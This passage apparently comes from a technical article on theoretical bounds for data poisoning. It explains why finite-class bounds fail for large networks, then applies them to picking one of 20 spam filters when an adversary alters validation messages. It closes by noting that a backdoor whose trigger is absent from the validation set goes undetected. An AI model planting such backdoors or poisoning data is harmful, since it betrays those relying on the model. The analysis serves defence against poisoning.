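Even one altered token raises the guarantee to 1.05, or 105 percentage points. A bound that is useless for a single token cannot explain why 250 documents succeed and 100 fail, even if the formula seems to reflect the near-constant number of documents in the experiments.

If we treat tokens as independent examples, the sampling term √(log m / (2n)) is 0.53 for these models even without an adversary, which is worse than the error rate of a coin toss. Trained networks do far better on clean data, so the number of possible settings is a poor measure of how they learn. The VC dimension is no more useful, since for common networks it is at least of the order of the number of parameters.

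### Choosing among a few trained models

The finite-class bounds become useful again once training is over. Suppose the company has trained 20 spam filters with different settings, each a large neural network, and wants to choose one using a validation set of 10,000 labelled messages. The class now has 20 members, so log m is 3.0 regardless of how many parameters each network has.

If the company picks the filter with the fewest validation errors, an untargeted adversary who alters 0.1 per cent of the validation set can raise the chosen filter's average error to at most 1.4 percentage points above that of the best of the 20. If the adversary alters 1 per cent, the limit is 3.2 points. A targeted adversary can exploit near ties here too. If the two best filters differ by half a point and disagree on enough messages, altering 1 per cent of the set is usually enough to decide which one the company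 picks.

Exponential weights limits this influence. For a budget of 0.1 per cent, its excess error in the targeted game is at most 7.7 points, plus 1.2 for sampling. This bound is lower if one of the filters is good. If the best filter misclassifies 2 per cent of mail and the company sets t = 200, the sampler's error on clean data is at most 2 + 1.5 + 1.2 = 4.7 per cent. The adversary can multiply the probability of a wrong answer by at most exp(2tη) = 1.49, so the error under attack is at most 7.0 per cent, an excess of 5.0 points. To use this method, the company only has to compute 20 validation errors and make one random draw.

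These limits require the validation messages to be independent of the candidates. An adversary who reads the validation set before poisoning the training data could produce a filter that does well on those 10,000 messages and badly on others. The company can prevent this by collecting the validation set after training.

The limits also compare the chosen filter only with the other candidates, and only on genuine mail. If one filter has a backdoor whose trigger does not appear in the validation messages, its validation error looks normal, and the sampler may draw it even when nobody has altered the validation set. If all 20 filters learned from the same poisoned text, they may all have the same backdoor, in which case no method of choosing among them can avoid it.
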